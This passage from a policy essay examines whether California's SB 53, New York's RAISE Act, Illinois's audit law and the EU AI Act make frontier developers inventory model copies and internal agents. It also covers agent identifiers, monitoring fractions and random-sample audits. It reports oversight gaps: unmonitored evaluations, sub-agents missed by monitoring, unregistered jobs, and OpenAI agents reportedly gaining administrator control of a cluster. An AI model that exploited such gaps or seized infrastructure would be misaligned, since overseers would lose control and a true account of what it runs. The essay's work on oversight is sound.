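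Some copies may fall outside SB 53. The law counts later fine-tuning toward a model's training total, so a fine-tuned derivative of a frontier model is also a frontier model. But it doesn't mention distillation, and a small model trained from scratch on a larger one's answers may need far fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold. An early checkpoint, saved before the training run passed that threshold, might not count either. An inventory made only to satisfy SB 53 could therefore omit distilled models and early checkpoints.

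Contractors and outside testers are also hard to classify. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but not if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. People who rate answers for a vendor or run security tests are therefore probably not using a deployed model. The law doesn't define internal use, so it is unclear whether their use counts as internal. Anthropic treated the same kind of user as internal for eleven months, with its classifiers switched off.

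SB 53 supports an inventory mainly indirectly. A developer must comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a company whose framework promised a complete list of running copies would be legally bound to keep one. Unfortunately, the risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason not to make that promise.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer told the state that it had stopped every copy of a model and staff later found another, the statement could still be lawful, provided the search had been careful. The statement would be harder to defend as reasonable if the developer had no inventory of its copies.

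Earlier drafts of SB 53 went further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public documents, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The new protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, although a contractor may well be the first to notice that a vendor's key gives access to a model it shouldn't.

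### New York, Illinois and the EU

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same summaries of internal-use risk as SB 53, and in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues describe the two texts as substantially identical. A developer that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas California requires only notice.

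New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people, but not its models or how many copies it runs. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show who operates frontier models.

One clause depends on where copies run, because it limits the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". On a literal reading, a developer with no other connection to the state would have to know where its copies run to decide whether a model was covered. In practice, large developers will presumably assume that all their models are covered. A more useful clause, which has no counterpart in SB 53, lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements. The office might therefore be able to ask for an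 inventory without waiting for a new law.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in early July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the law's main addition as a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment.

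A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded the signed law gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need. The auditors must assess the developer's internal controls and explain their method, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days.

An auditor can only hold a developer to the commitments in its framework, so a vague framework leaves little to check. If a developer promises that every internal agent with access to the weights will run under a monitor, the auditor needs a list of those agents to sample from, and then has to ask whether the list is complete. The Illinois text doesn't mention an inventory, but its audit requirement is probably the most likely of the state rules to make developers build one.

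In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act isn't explicit about whether those duties cover internal use. The code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act, is clearer. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that a developer's report on a model describe how the model has been used and is expected to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. To write that description, a developer needs to know its kinds of use but not every running copy, since one line for "coding agents" would cover 30,000 of them.

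The code's registry of places that store unreleased weights is the only duty described here that a developer plainly cannot meet without a list. But it covers only stored checkpoints, the first of the four lists.

### Proposals that go further

Researchers have proposed that developers disclose more about internal use, partly because these laws leave so much to developers' discretion. Under these proposals, though, developers would mostly provide descriptions and totals.

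| Proposal | Checkpoints | Replicas | Callers | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | How internal models relate to released ones | Only as a share of computing | Approximate number and seniority of staff with access | How long they typically run without human steering |
| Delaney and colleagues | Mainly the most capable or riskiest model | Not listed | Signs of insider threats, given confidentially to regulators | Risks described, not individual agents |
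| GovAI | Not listed | Not listed | Only by type of deployment | Share of their output that monitors read |
| Stix and colleagues | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the overseer |

Charnock and colleagues considered asking developers for the number of internal deployments active at any one time. They ranked it below questions about what the models do, how much autonomy they have and how developers monitor them. That seems right for a public report, since an outsider can learn little about risk from a figure like "30,000 agents". However, they expect most of the cost of reporting to come from the initial setup, including "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internal models. They evidently think a developer needs that inventory to answer their other questions, even if it never publishes it.

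They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A developer would have to report a new use in research or engineering even if it believed its existing safety argument covered that use, so that every significant use was recorded. They accept that such changes may be frequent and that developers might rush the reports.

Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting standard for California, New York and the EU. Each time a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a report arguing that the model is safe to use. It is unclear whether the developer would have to write a new report if an older model lost its monitoring.

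The 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite it among the proposals for regular reporting and for outside evaluations or oversight bodies. An overseer with enough authority could ask for any of the four lists, but would get a complete list only if the developer had kept one.

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, asks developers to report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. This request is the hardest to meet without an inventory. GovAI also asks them to report how often invented examples of harmful behaviour reach a human reviewer, how often reviewers escalate them, and how long detection takes. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring,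 and they haven't published enough for outsiders to judge how well it works.

The difficulty with a fraction is its denominator. Suppose a developer knows of 1,000 billion tokens of internal output in a month and monitors 970 billion of them. It reports 97 per cent. If unlisted runs produced another 200 billion, the true figure is

970 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 81 per cent.

The developer can detect the error only by measuring output at every replica, including those inside training runs.

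*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but notes that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. The figure may have been accurate for the traffic it counted, but a reader who took it to cover everything OpenAI ran would have been badly misled. GovAI's breakdown by type of deployment matters because it would have made the lack of monitoring on evaluations hard to overlook.

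### Identifiers for agents

An agent that starts and finishes between two reports can be counted later only if it leaves a lasting record. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, along with information that others could look up. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) includes such identifiers among several shared systems for connecting what agents do with the people responsible. These proposals largely concern agents that deal with strangers, such as an online shop, but a developer could use the same method for its own agents.

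The identifier can be a long random number that points to a record. The record would hold the items already listed for Anthropic's agents, including the checkpoint, the harness, the responsible team and the agent's permissions. It would also need an expiry time and the name of whoever issued the identifier.

The agent shouldn't choose its own identifier. The names OpenAI's agents chose on their message board were not a reliable way to count them. A separate service inside the company could issue each identifier and sign it cryptographically, and an endpoint could check the signature before answering a request. If the agent deals with another company, that company can check who issued the identifier but still has to decide whether to trust the issuer's records.

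It is better for the harness to ask the issuing service for a new identifier for each sub-agent, presenting the parent's identifier as evidence. Copying the parent's identifier is the simplest method, but it makes a tree of 156 agents look like one agent. When the service issues a new identifier, it can record the parent and the first session, refuse any permission the parent lacks, and make the identifier expire no later than the parent's. Staff could then count the sub-agents separately and block the whole tree by refusing any identifier that traces back to the first session. An agent meant to outlive its parent would need a new registration and a team that agrees to be responsible for it.

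None of this reveals an agent that has no identifier, because searching the records returns only the agents that somebody registered. The missing registration becomes noticeable only if the agent has to present an identifier to get something it needs, such as an answer from an endpoint, which a job with its own copy of the weights doesn't need.

### Whether the law should require a register

One objection to a central register is that it would help thieves, because a complete list shows where every copy of the weights is, who can reach it and which copies nobody monitors. This concern is serious, and it became more so in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. A register that those agents could read or alter would have been worse than no register at all.

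The developer can reduce the danger by leaving credentials and keys out of the register, storing it where research workloads can't reach it, and limiting who may see more than a few entries at once. It can also keep the full register to itself. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing high-level summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. SB 53 already limits access to reports on internal use to state staff who need to know. But a copy held by the state could still be stolen, and officials rarely need the address of every server.

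Another objection is that registration slows research. Suppose 2,000 researchers each start five jobs a day and spend 30 seconds filling in a form for each:

2,000 × 5 × 30 seconds ≈ 83 hours a day,

or the working time of about ten people. Few companies would miss ten people out of 2,000, but researchers would resent the form and some would fill it in carelessly. If the launching software reads the checkpoint, the account and the machine for itself, most of that time disappears and the entries are more accurate. Setting up such a system across several clouds would cost much more than the forms. Charnock and colleagues did not analyse these costs and only expect them to fall after the first report, so the objection is still partly open. A fair compromise might be to let small experiments start immediately with an automatic entry and require a person's approval only for jobs with tools or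 sensitive access.

Short-lived jobs are a good argument against requiring developers to file the register with a government. At the illustrative rate of 1,500 new agents a minute, a developer would start about 194 million in 90 days. No official could use a quarterly filing of that length, and it would be out of date on arrival. The developer could still store the log, which would take up less than 400 GB a quarter at the earlier estimate of one kilobyte per entry. It would therefore be more useful to require developers to keep the log, and to produce from it a list of the copies running at any stated moment, than to make them submit everything. Such a list would also be closer to what is needed for a stop order. Regulators could set a deadline for producing it, much as CISA did for special searches.

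The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't verify a register. Charnock and colleagues concede that a report's accuracy is hard to confirm without access to the developer's models and infrastructure. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, since regulators can later use the written reports against them. That may deter lying, but most of the gaps described so far came from things the company had overlooked. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted the contractors' platforms because nobody had thought of them as a risk, and a written record doesn't correct such an oversight. Developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey on internal safeguards are also self-reports, so a company that says it logs all staff use can only be describing the use it knows about.

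Outsiders have learned more when companies gave them access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by sub-agents and did not cover traffic outside Claude Code. METR has also assessed internal-use risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and Charnock and colleagues report that all four let it work with their strongest internal models. These assessments depend on the companies' consent, which the Illinois audits will not require.

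An auditor wouldn't have to check every entry. The auditor could pick servers at random from purchase records and cloud invoices, ask what each was running at a stated time, and compare the answers with the register and the machines' own records. If 2 per cent of servers held unlisted copies, a sample of 150 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 per cent,

whether the company had 1,500 servers or 50,000. The auditor would still have to recognise the copy, and the sample would miss any server absent from the purchase records and invoices. It would also say little about agents, most of which run on ordinary computers. For those, the auditor could run the test with harmless agents suggested earlier for Anthropic, without warning the team that keeps the register.
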